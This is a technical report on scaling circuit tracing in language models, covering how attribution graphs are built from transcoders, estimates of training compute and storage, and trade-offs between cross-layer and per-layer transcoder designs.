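# Scaling circuit tracing to larger models, longer prompts and generated text

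## How circuit tracing works and what makes it expensive

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining how a language model produced a particular output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to describe the computation inside neural networks in terms people can follow. A researcher replaces part of the model with a more readable approximation, then draws a graph of the steps that lead from the prompt to the next word. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, introduced the version of the method that other groups have since copied and modified.

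One example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which a small research model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the acronym. The model has to pick out three initials, put them in order and allow for the N already in the prompt. A trace should show where each of these steps happens.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, fragments of words or special characters. It outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. Software converts the logits into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

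Each token position has a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it, so later layers can still use the results of earlier ones. A typical layer does this in two steps. Attention moves information between positions, for instance from "Digital" to the end of the prompt. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each position separately, using many simple units called neurons.

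Researchers have found interpretable circuits of neurons in vision models, but neurons in language models are harder to interpret because most are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

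Researchers use sparse features to try to separate the concepts that neurons mix together. A feature is a learned unit that is active on few tokens and often corresponds to a concept people can recognise, such as the word "digital" or the state of being inside an acronym. To learn these features, researchers train a network with far more features than the model has dimensions in its residual stream, and they penalise it for using many at once. Features mix concepts less than neurons do, but some still respond to unrelated things. For example, Ameisen and colleagues kept one feature in a group about Michael Jordan even though it responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

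The best-known network of this kind, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), reconstructs a model's activations at one point. It shows what the model represents there but not how the model computed it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) therefore used transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for the MLP. Researchers can then trace the computation from feature to feature without going through the MLP's hard-to-interpret neurons.

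### Training the replacement

Researchers carry out the first stage of the pipeline once per model. They run the model over a large body of text, record the MLP's inputs and outputs in every layer, and train transcoders to predict the outputs from the inputs. Each transcoder feature has an encoder, the direction in the residual stream it responds to, and a decoder, the vector it writes when active. A feature stays at zero if its input falls below a threshold.

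Two numbers describe how well the training went. L0 is the average number of features active per token. Normalised reconstruction error is the squared error of the reconstruction divided by the squared magnitude of the target. An error of zero means perfect reconstruction, and a transcoder that always output zeros would have an error of one. Neither number is very informative without the other, because a transcoder can usually reach a lower error by activating more features, which gives the reader of the graph more features to examine.

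In a per-layer transcoder (PLT), features write only to the output of their own layer's MLP. Ameisen and colleagues chose a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Models often amplify the same information across many layers. A CLT can represent this repeated amplification as a single feature, which shortens paths in the graph, but it needs many more decoder weights and therefore takes more compute to train per feature.

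### From one prompt to a graph

Replacing the MLPs with the trained transcoders gives a replacement model that can run by itself. However, its errors compound from layer to layer, and its output often differs from the original's. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt and copy its attention patterns, which set how much each position draws on each earlier one, and the denominators from its normalisation steps, which rescale the residual stream. They then measure the gap between each MLP's true output and its reconstruction, and add that gap back as a constant.

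The local replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. This is true by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

The point of freezing so much is to make the remaining interactions linear. Once attention and normalisation are constants, the only nonlinear step left is the threshold on each feature. The direct effect of a source feature *s* on a target *t* is then a single number:

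edge(*s* → *t*) = activation of *s* × weight(*s* → *t*)

The weight sums every route from the decoder of *s* to the encoder of *t*, including direct routes along the residual stream and routes through attention to a later position. A feature's incoming edges sum to its input before the threshold. The researcher finds these edges by running a separate backward pass through the original model from each target feature. A backward pass, which is also used in training, computes how one quantity depends on everything before it.

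Circuit tracing produces an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each position, the logits of likely outputs, and error nodes. An error node represents the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reconstruct. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to an error node stops there.

In the acronym graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by affecting where the model attends. The graph would miss that effect because it holds attention patterns fixed, so it shows what information moved between positions but not why.

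### Scoring the graph

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the computation the features account for and how much is left to error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas. The first step for both scores is to take the absolute value of each edge weight and rescale the weights so that the inputs to each node sum to one. The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights, and a node's influence on the output is the total strength of all paths from it to the output logit.

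The replacement score is the share of influence from input tokens to the output that travels only through features, not error nodes. The completeness score is more lenient. It is the average share of each node's inputs that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

Suppose a logit gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets half its input from a token and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.40, because only 0.8 × 0.5 of the influence traces all the way back to the prompt. Completeness averages the two nodes' non-error shares, 0.8 for the logit and 0.5 for the feature, with weights of 1 and 0.8, which gives 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67. The gap widens as chains get longer, because paths can end in an error node at every added step, while completeness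 stays high if features explain most of each step. A graph can therefore have a high completeness score even when little of the influence can be traced back to the prompt.

### Pruning, grouping and reading

Even a short prompt produces a graph too large to view in full. A pruning algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the output, keeps the most influential, and then does the same for edges. For a prompt about an "International Advanced Security Group", the default setting of Ameisen and colleagues leaves 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, counting pruned nodes as errors. A looser setting leaves 236 nodes and a score of 0.87. Heavier pruning makes the graph easier to read but explains less of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues say they picked their thresholds by hand.

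Researchers must then label each remaining feature by looking at passages of text on which it is active and at the output tokens it promotes. Many features turn out to have nearly the same role. For example, three features active on the token "Digital" respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but for this prompt all that matters is that the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues group nodes with similar roles into a "supernode", which they treat as a single node. They tried to automate this by clustering, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed. Researchers therefore still have to use their judgement, and two careful people could group the same graph differently.

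After grouping, the acronym graph is small, with three paths that start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Along each path, features for the word promote features for saying its first letter in the right place, and these feed into a "say DAG" supernode and the "DAG" logit. Other features, active inside acronyms and after an opening N, also raise the logit.

### Testing by intervention

All of this describes the local replacement model, so researchers test whether the original model works the same way by changing its features and measuring the effects. For the acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues took one supernode at a time, set its features to the negative of their normal activation, and measured the other supernodes and the output. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the "say DA_" features,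 as the graph predicts. Suppressing "say _A", a supernode with a single feature, barely changed the output until the researchers increased the intervention's strength fivefold.

These tests are weaker than they may seem. The researchers hold attention fixed during the intervention, so the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost guaranteed, as they acknowledge. The informative result is whether effects also appear further down the chain. For each supernode, they also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the output. That is reasonable for testing whether a mechanism exists, but it makes the tests a poor measure of the mechanism's strength.

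### The starting point in March 2025

Ameisen and colleagues applied the pipeline to an 18-layer research model, which produced the acronym, and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), is devoted to Haiku. The largest CLTs had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku.

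The prompts were short, such as a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a sum, or a rhyming couplet. Each graph explained one target token. Even for the couplet, the main graph traces back from one word, "rabbit", at the end of the second line. Ameisen and colleagues used 260 short passages for their quantitative comparisons, and said they used no more because graphs are expensive to generate.

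Human effort was already a constraint at this size. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a post that accompanied the two papers, reports that understanding the circuits took "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues similarly report that, when the method works, a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting validation. But they estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so each successful explanation takes more hours on average than these figures suggest.

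In May 2025 Anthropic released an open-source library for circuit tracing. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the library, with examples on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, two small models whose weights anyone can download. Outside researchers could then generate graphs without building the whole pipeline, as long as someone had already trained transcoders for their model.

### Five costs that grow with scale

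Larger models and longer texts require more resources at five points in the pipeline. Transcoders must be trained before any tracing can begin, and every model needs its own, with more layers to cover in a deeper model. Storage also grows, both for the transcoders' weights and for the recorded activations they train on.

Unexplained error limits how much of the model's computation researchers can explain. If a dictionary is too small to hold a feature for every concept in the model, the remainder goes into error nodes. Researchers can train a larger dictionary to reduce this error, but that brings back the first two problems.

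Computing a full graph takes a backward pass for every active feature at every position, so a longer prompt needs more passes, and each pass takes more compute in a larger model. Tracing generated text multiplies the compute again if every output token needs its own graph.

Finally, circuit tracing takes researchers' time, because they have to label features and decide which ones belong together. Faster hardware doesn't reduce this work. In its March 2025 post, Anthropic expected that tracing the thousands of words in a modern model's reasoning would require improving both the method and the way people make sense of its results, perhaps with help from AI.

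## Estimating the cost of training and storing a replacement model

Before training a CLT, one can roughly estimate its compute and storage requirements from four numbers: the total number of features *N*, the number of layers *L* in the model under study, the width *d* of its residual stream, and the number of training tokens *T*.

### Counting parameters

Every feature has one encoder, a vector of *d* numbers, so *N* features need *N*·*d* encoder parameters in either kind of transcoder. The decoders make the difference. A PLT feature writes to one MLP output and needs one decoder vector, which adds another *N*·*d* parameters. A CLT feature needs a separate decoder vector for its own layer and for each later one. A feature in the first layer therefore has *L* decoder vectors, and a feature in the last layer has one. If every layer has the same number of features, the average is (*L* + 1)/2,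 which Ameisen and colleagues round to *L*/2. Leaving out biases and thresholds, which add very little, the totals are:

PLT parameters ≈ 2 · *N* · *d*

CLT parameters ≈ *N* · *d* · (1 + *L*/2)

With equal numbers of features, a CLT is about 7 times the size of a set of PLTs for a 26-layer model and about 20 times the size for an 80-layer model.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a Google release of SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, describes CLT parameters as growing with the square of the number of layers, while the formula above grows only in proportion to *L*. Both are right, because *Gemma Scope 2* holds the number of features per layer fixed, so *N* also grows with depth. Doubling a model's depth while keeping the same dictionary width at every layer therefore quadruples the number of parameters.

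The totals are large even for small models. The documentation of *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tracing library, lists two CLTs for Gemma 2 2B, with 426,000 and 2.5 million features. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on the models, the 2B model has 26 layers, a width of 2,304 and about 2.6 billion parameters. By the formula, the larger CLT has about 80 billion parameters, roughly 30 times as many as the model it explains. At two bytes per parameter, the larger CLT takes up 160 GB and the smaller one 27 GB. Neither fits in the 15 GB of memory on a free Colab GPU, so the library can keep weights in ordinary memory or on disk and load them when a trace needs them.

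### From parameters to GPU hours

The usual unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. On the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because it computes both how the loss depends on each weight and how it depends on each activation. Together that makes six operations:

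Training FLOP ≈ 6 · parameters · *T*

The rule counts every feature on every token, although only a few hundred are active. It also overestimates the compute for the encoders, since training doesn't need to compute gradients for their inputs. This hardly matters for a CLT, where nearly all the parameters are in the decoders, but it inflates the estimate for PLTs by up to a fifth.

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the cost of CLTs for two Gemma 2 models, and their estimates can be compared with the rule's. The layer counts and widths below come from *Gemma 2*, and the rows marked "by the rule" were calculated for this report.

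| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 26 | 42 |
| Width | 2,304 | 3,584 |
| Features | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Parameters, by the rule | 65 billion | 394 billion |
| FLOP, by the rule | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 7.1 × 10²¹ |
| FLOP, published estimate | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ |
| H100 hours, published estimate | 210 | 3,844 |

The rule comes within about 3% of both estimates. This confirms the formula but is weak evidence about real training runs, because the published figures are also estimates, probably from much the same calculation.

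The last row assumes that an H100, a GPU that many AI companies use for training, runs at 50% of its peak speed. NVIDIA advertises a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, but according to a footnote in its datasheet, the peak for ordinary workloads is half that, or about 989 trillion. The higher figure requires weights with zeros in a fixed pattern that the chip can skip, and a transcoder's sparsity doesn't follow such a pattern. At 50% of the lower peak, the chip performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour, and dividing the FLOP estimates by this number gives roughly the published hours.

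The 9B model has about 3.5 times as many parameters as the 2B model, but training its CLT takes 18 times as much compute. The number of features increases by a factor of 2.5, the width by 1.6 and the number of training tokens by 3, and the extra layers add another factor of 1.6. Compute rises this quickly because larger dictionaries also need more training data. Ameisen and colleagues increased the number of training steps almost in proportion to the number of features, so for a given model, doubling the features nearly quadruples the compute. They call this a best guess from earlier experiments, not a precise scaling law.

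Anthropic's largest run on the 18-layer research model used about 3 billion training tokens for 10 million features, and its largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku used about 16 billion tokens for 30 million features. Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's depth or width, so outsiders can't use the formula to work out how much compute it took to train that CLT.

### An 80-layer example

This estimate uses a hypothetical model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192. A standard transformer of this shape has about 12 · *L* · *d*² parameters, or 64 billion, which is large for an open model but much smaller than frontier models. The estimate assumes that the model's transcoders have the same feature and token counts as the largest Haiku run. All figures in the table are calculated from the formulas above, assuming two bytes per parameter and 50% of peak speed.

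| 30 million features, 16 billion tokens | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder parameters | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Decoder parameters | 9.8 × 10¹² | 2.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Total parameters | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 4.9 × 10¹¹ |
| Size of the weights | 20 TB | 1 TB |
| Training FLOP | 9.7 × 10²³ | 4.7 × 10²² |
| H100 hours | 540,000 | 26,000 |

The CLT has about 150 times as many parameters as the model it is meant to explain. Training needs far more memory than the finished weights take up. A common setup with the Adam optimiser uses about 16 bytes per parameter for the weight, its gradient, two running averages and a higher-precision copy of the weight. For the CLT, that comes to 160 TB. NVIDIA lists 80 GB of memory for an H100. If 64 GB of that goes to parameters and the rest to the batch in progress, each GPU can hold 4 billion parameters and the CLT needs about 2,500 GPUs. Training on that many GPUs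 takes nine days.

The PLTs would fit on about 125 GPUs and would also take nine days to train. The run times match because compute grows in proportion to parameters, so each GPU does the same amount of work in both cases. A group with fewer than 2,500 GPUs could train the CLT more slowly only if it stored some of the weights elsewhere.

The comparison gives the CLT and the PLTs the same number of features, but Ameisen and colleagues found that a CLT needs fewer features to reach a given level of performance. They also found that, at equal training cost, the CLT did as well as the PLTs or better on their metrics. The next section covers how to choose between them and how to reduce the cost of either.

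The example may also have too few features. Using 100 million features for this model would require 3.3 times the parameters and up to 3.3 times the tokens, so compute could rise as much as elevenfold, to roughly 6 million H100 hours.

### How real runs compare

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source library for training CLTs and report a run that can be compared with the rule's estimate. They trained a CLT on Llama-3.2-1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, using 300 million tokens. The run took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100 hours. With the model's width of 2,048, the rule gives about 20 H100 hours.

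That gap means the run achieved about 7% of the GPUs' peak speed instead of 50%. The true figure may be lower, because the library skips some arithmetic for inactive features once features are sparse enough. Data loading and communication between GPUs could each explain part of the loss. At the same efficiency, the 80-layer CLT would take nearly 4 million H100 hours.

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report an efficiency of 50.8% of peak in *Gemma Scope*, the predecessor of *Gemma Scope 2*, but for a simpler network than a CLT. They trained a single-layer SAE with 131,000 features on eight of Google's TPU chips. They had tuned the system carefully, and a single-layer SAE has none of a CLT's cross-layer traffic. A group without an infrastructure team should probably plan for an efficiency closer to that of Draye and colleagues, or measure its own in a short trial run.

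Token counts vary even more than efficiency. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for their smallest SAEs and 16 billion for those with a million features. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) reports that the loss for PLTs on Llama 3.1 8B levelled off after about 4,000 steps with a batch size of 4,096. If the batch size counts tokens, that is only about 16 million tokens, a thousandth of the Haiku run. A flat loss curve is weak evidence that training is complete, because the loss is an average over all tokens. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens would have appeared about 16 times, which is hardly enough to learn a feature for it.

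A compute estimate also has to include trial runs whose results go unused. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists its compute in hours on the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Training five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B took about 140 hours in total, while runs and parameter sweeps on a single layer of the same model took about 300. Such sweeps are practical for PLTs because researchers can tune the settings on one layer. A CLT's layers can't be tuned separately, so its trial runs have to use a smaller dictionary or a smaller model, and the best settings may change with size. In Ameisen and colleagues' runs on Haiku, for instance, L0 rose with the size of the CLT until they increased the sparsity penalty to compensate.

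### Storing activations

Transcoders train on recorded MLP inputs and outputs, so each token gives two vectors of *d* numbers per layer. At two bytes per number:

Activation storage ≈ 4 · *L* · *d* · *T* bytes

For the 80-layer model, this is 2.6 MB per token, compared with a few bytes for the token's text. For 16 billion tokens, it is 42 PB, about 2,000 times the size of the finished CLT. PLTs on every layer need the same amount of storage, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of features.

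Lieberum and colleagues stored data on nearly this scale, saving about 20 PiB of activations to disk at four bytes per number. Activations for 8 billion tokens at one point in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 TiB. They kept the data to retrain SAEs with different settings, and calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once.

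Researchers can instead stream activations by running the model during training, passing its activations straight to the transcoder and then discarding them. Lieberum and colleagues say this makes more sense if disk space or reading speed is limited, or if the researchers already know which settings they want. In the 80-layer example, one pass of the model over 16 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1,200 H100 hours. That is 0.2% of the compute used to train the CLT, so generating the activations again for a second run would barely change the total. For the PLTs it is over 4%, and a group that trains many versions on the same data would have to repeat that pass each time. Storage is therefore easier to justify for PLTs and for small experiments than for one very large CLT.

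Streaming still needs a buffer, because neighbouring tokens resemble one another and training works better on a mixture. Ameisen and colleagues shuffle their data token by token and report significantly worse results without shuffling. Lieberum and colleagues shuffle within buckets of about a million activations and suspect, but have not tested, that a perfect shuffle would add little. A bucket of a million tokens from all layers of the 80-layer model would take 2.6 TB.

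To reduce storage, Draye and colleagues store each number in one byte and then apply a standard compression program. They report that this shrinks the data by up to 3.6 times and introduces a reconstruction error of 12.5%. The transcoder therefore learns from slightly wrong inputs and targets, and they don't report how much of that error ends up in the attribution graphs. Even with 3.6-fold compression, the 80-layer example would need about 12 PB.

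Their storage figures put the uncompressed Llama run at about 20 TB, but the formula gives 39 TB. Their number matches storing one vector of two-byte values per layer instead of two. They also put the compressed size at around 4 TB, although compressing 20 TB by a factor of 3.6 would leave more than 5 TB. A small test that records a few million tokens and measures the files would settle such questions before anyone buys disks.

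Reading the data back can be as hard as storing it. A transcoder is a shallow network that needs little computation per token, so it processes data quickly. Lieberum and colleagues had to read more than 1 GiB per second to keep up with training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B, and they built shared servers so that several training jobs could use each read from disk. In the 80-layer example, reading 42 PB in nine days requires a sustained rate of about 54 GB per second.

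### Moving data between accelerators

Data parallelism, the usual way to train on many accelerators (GPUs or similar chips), can't work for a large CLT. Each accelerator has to hold a full copy of the network and process different tokens, and they all combine their gradients after every step. The 80-layer CLT doesn't fit on one accelerator, and its gradients alone would come to 20 TB per step at two bytes per value.

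Ameisen and colleagues instead shard the features, so that each accelerator stores a different subset of them. A training step then has four stages:

1. Each accelerator receives the MLP inputs and target outputs for the same batch of tokens.
2. It computes which of its own features are active and what they contribute to the predicted MLP outputs.
3. An operation called an all-reduce adds up these partial predictions across all accelerators and gives each of them the total.
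4. Each accelerator compares the total with the targets and updates its own features.

With feature sharding, accelerators exchange predictions instead of gradients, which greatly reduces traffic between them. Draye and colleagues found that feature sharding used much less memory per GPU than data parallelism and trained faster. McDougall and colleagues also split the decoder weights across many devices and kept data parallelism to a minimum.

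The all-reduce is still much larger for a CLT than for PLTs. An accelerator that holds PLT features from one layer contributes only to that layer's MLP output, so it exchanges *d* numbers per token. CLT features write to many layers, so the accelerators have to combine predictions for all *L* layers. Each accelerator does the same amount of arithmetic in both cases, because it has room for the same number of parameters. Ameisen and colleagues therefore estimate that a CLT needs *L* times as much network bandwidth, and they advise spending more time measuring and optimising the network when training CLTs.

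For a batch of 4,096 tokens in the 80-layer example, the predictions take up 67 MB per accelerator with PLTs and 5.4 GB with a CLT. NVIDIA lists the bandwidth of NVLink, its fast connection between GPUs, as 900 GB per second, so one transfer of 5.4 GB takes at least 6 milliseconds. An all-reduce moves the data about twice, and connections between servers are usually slower. An H100 holding 4 billion parameters needs about 200 milliseconds for the arithmetic on the same batch, so communication could be several times slower than over NVLink and still take less time than the arithmetic.

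That room shrinks if the arithmetic gets faster. Most of the decoder's operations are multiplications by features that are zero. Ameisen and colleagues say that sparse kernels, specialised code that skips these multiplications, could in principle cut a CLT's operations by a factor of up to *L*/2, but they hadn't implemented them. In the 80-layer example, a fortyfold reduction would bring the arithmetic down to about 5 milliseconds, less than the time needed to exchange the predictions. The accelerators would then spend much of each step waiting for the network. Ameisen and colleagues suggest dividing the decoder by its outputs instead of its features, so that accelerators exchange only the few active features for each token, but they hadn't tried this either.

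## Choosing a cheaper replacement model

A group that lacks the compute to train a full CLT can train PLTs, train a CLT with fewer decoder weights, reduce the compute per training step, or use transcoders that others have released. It can also skip training and trace the model's own neurons, which a later section covers. The choice depends on how much a CLT improves on PLTs, because in the 80-layer example a CLT takes about 20 times as much compute as PLTs with the same number of features.

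### What the extra decoders buy

Ameisen and colleagues compared a CLT with PLTs on their 18-layer model, giving each 10 million features in total. They published these scores for two example prompts:

| | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length (first prompt) | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score (second prompt) | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score (second prompt) | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Averages over a larger set of prompts also favoured the CLT.

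The prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" shows why CLT graphs have shorter paths. Its PLT graph has a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the CLT graph, features in layer 1 replace the whole chain. PLT graphs therefore have more nodes to label. They are also more fragile, because if the transcoder for one layer has no Copenhagen feature, the chain ends in an error node.

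Path length seems to explain most of the difference in replacement scores. The completeness scores are nearly equal, so features account for about the same share of a typical node's input in both graphs. For the CLT, that share is 0.80 and a path has 2.3 steps, so about 0.80^2.3, or 0.60, of the influence should trace back to the prompt. For the PLTs, the same calculation gives 0.78^3.7, or 0.40. The measured scores are close, at 0.61 and 0.37, but this is only a rough check because the path lengths come from a different prompt. This suggests that PLTs reproduce each step about as well as a CLT does, but lose more because their paths are longer.

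In this comparison, however, the CLT had about five times as many parameters as the PLTs.

### The comparison at equal cost

A second test gives some support to Ameisen and colleagues' finding that CLTs match or beat PLTs at equal training compute, depending on the metric. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, for *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint report by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. They gave the PLTs four times as many features per layer so that the parameter counts roughly matched. On 260 prompts, the CLTs generally had higher replacement scores at the levels of sparsity that matter for circuit tracing, though the PLTs were "not dramatically worse".

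Both tests used shallow models. The small version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, so a CLT feature has just under four times as many parameters as a PLT feature. In the 80-layer example, PLTs with the same budget could have about 20 times as many features, which might be enough to overtake the CLT. But a deeper model may also have longer chains of repeated features, which would favour the CLT. Neither test shows which effect is larger, so a group with a deep model and a limited budget has no strong reason to insist on a CLT.

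### When a CLT hides a step

CLTs can also, arguably, give the wrong explanation. A CLT's early features can write directly to late layers, so it can replace a multi-step computation with several one-step shortcuts. The outputs still match, but the graph leaves out the intermediate steps.

One research group tested this on a tiny network. They had set its weights by hand, so they knew the true circuit. The two-layer network takes four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each +1 or −1, and determines whether both *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. ReLU, used below, keeps a number if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero.

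- The first layer computes *e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1), *f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1), *g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1) and *h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1). If *a* and *b* differ, one of *e* and *f* is 1. If they are equal, both are 0. The same goes for *g* and *h* with the other pair.
- The second layer computes *i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

The group then trained a CLT and PLTs on all 16 possible inputs. Both reconstructed the network's outputs perfectly. The PLTs learned a second-layer feature that reads the results of the first layer, as the real network does. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT used no second-layer features, and its first-layer features wrote the final answer directly.

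It could do this because the answer is "yes" for only four of the 16 inputs, and a separate feature can detect each one. For example, ReLU(*a* − *b* + *c* − *d* − 3) is 1 when *a* and *c* are +1 and *b* and *d* are −1, and 0 for every other input. Four such features form a lookup table that gives the right answer in one step. The real network can't work this way, because it fails if its second layer no longer receives the results of the first.

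The difference also affects predictions about unfamiliar inputs. If *a* is 2, *b* is −1, and *c* and *d* are both 1, the original network outputs 1, while a lookup table made of these four features outputs 0.

The usual training objective encourages such shortcuts. Ameisen and colleagues penalise each feature according to its activation multiplied by the length of its joined decoder vectors. A feature that writes equally strongly to four layers has a joined vector only twice as long as that of a feature writing to one layer, while four separate features would have four times the total length. Their penalty also levels off for large values, which can further reduce the penalty added by extra decoders.

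A lookup table can easily cover a network with 16 possible inputs, but a language model can't store an answer for every prompt. The same group still found suggestive signs of similar behavior in real models. In a CLT trained on GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while PLTs trained the same way had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, CLT graphs drew nearly all their influence from the first two layers, while influence in PLT graphs built up steadily with depth.

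The two methods also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B completes a memorised passage of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The PLT graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features made the model predict "selling" instead. They were also active on an invented licence that the model couldn't have memorised. The CLT graph had no equivalent features and suggested pure memorisation. Nobody knows the true circuit here, so the CLT could still be right about the licence, but the interventions are good evidence that it missed something the model uses.

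Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, a larger open model with 36 layers, and the number of active features peaked in layer 16. The crowding into the first layer seen in GPT-2 therefore doesn't happen in all CLTs, although shortcuts could still start from middle layers.

In Ameisen and colleagues' Copenhagen example, the PLT graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, but the CLT graph does not. They acknowledge that if the model really works that way, the CLT is wrong about the mechanism.

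A researcher who wants to know whether a model goes through an intermediate step should therefore not rely on a CLT graph alone. They can also build a PLT graph for the same prompt and look for features that the CLT graph lacks. A more direct test is to block the suspected intermediate result in the original model before it reaches later layers. If the behaviour disappears, the later layers were using that result, and the CLT merged steps that the model performs separately.

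### Designs between a PLT and a CLT

Several designs are meant to provide some of a CLT's benefits with fewer decoder weights. The table shows their parameter counts for the 80-layer example, calculated with the formulas from the previous section.

| Design | Total parameters |
|---|---|
| PLTs | 490 billion |
| PLTs with skip connections | 500 billion |
| CLT with transformations shared by all features | 700 billion |
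| CLT whose features write to at most five layers | 1.5 trillion |
| Full CLT | 10 trillion |

A skip connection adds a linear map from the MLP's input straight to the transcoder's output, so the sparse features only have to account for what the map can't. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) compared transcoders with and without skip connections at three dictionary sizes. Those with skip connections degraded the model's predictions less, and their features scored higher for interpretability on average. Transcoders with skip connections could also imitate a CLT in principle, because the connections pass an early feature's output on through later layers.

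Skip connections brought little benefit in circuit tracing, however. Lindsey and colleagues found that on GPT-2 they reduced reconstruction error but didn't improve the replacement score, so reconstruction error alone would have been misleading. The researchers suspect that skip connections also pass on errors from earlier layers. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, skip connections gave some advantage, though less than a CLT did.

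Ameisen and colleagues suggest sharing transformations between features. Each feature would have one decoder vector, and a single linear map for each pair of layers would convert every feature's output from the earlier layer to the later one. This would make the CLT in the example about 14 times smaller, but it would work only if features change in similar ways from layer to layer, an assumption they hadn't tested. Lindsey and colleagues tried a related design that ties decoder weights together, and it did no better than an ordinary CLT on GPT-2.

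Limiting how many layers ahead a feature can write would reduce the CLT's size about sevenfold and rule out the longest shortcuts, such as a feature in layer 1 writing to layer 60. The group behind the toy network proposed this limit but hadn't tested it. They also proposed penalising each decoder vector separately, so that features would no longer get a reduced penalty for writing to many layers. Hansen tried such a penalty on CLTs for Qwen3 models and reports little difference in how active features spread across layers. The change also made the strength of the penalty harder to set.

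Of these designs, only skip connections have been compared directly with PLTs, and their results in circuit tracing are weak. The other two are worth testing on a small model before a large run.

### Cheaper training steps

A group can also keep the full CLT and reduce the work in each step. Zhuo and colleagues did this on 128 GPUs with the two ideas that Ameisen and colleagues had left untried, sparse kernels and a decoder divided by output:

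| Method | Seconds per step | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder both divided by feature | 1.025 | 1.0× |
| Decoder divided by output | 0.552 | 1.9× |
| Decoder divided by output, with the fastest sparse kernel | 0.355 | 2.9× |

Splitting the decoder across GPUs by output nearly halves the step time even without a sparse kernel, because each GPU reads fewer decoder weights and exchanges less data with the others. The sparse kernel then looks up only the decoder rows it needs and adds them together.

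For a 36-layer model, the theoretical limit given by Ameisen and colleagues is an 18-fold reduction in arithmetic. The measured gain is much smaller, probably because reading weights from memory takes time even when there is little arithmetic. If each timed step covers 8,192 tokens in total, training on 3.2 billion tokens would take about 4,900 GPU hours instead of 14,200. The actual saving would be somewhat smaller because Zhuo and colleagues allow up to ten times as many active features early in training and reach the final number only after a quarter of the run.

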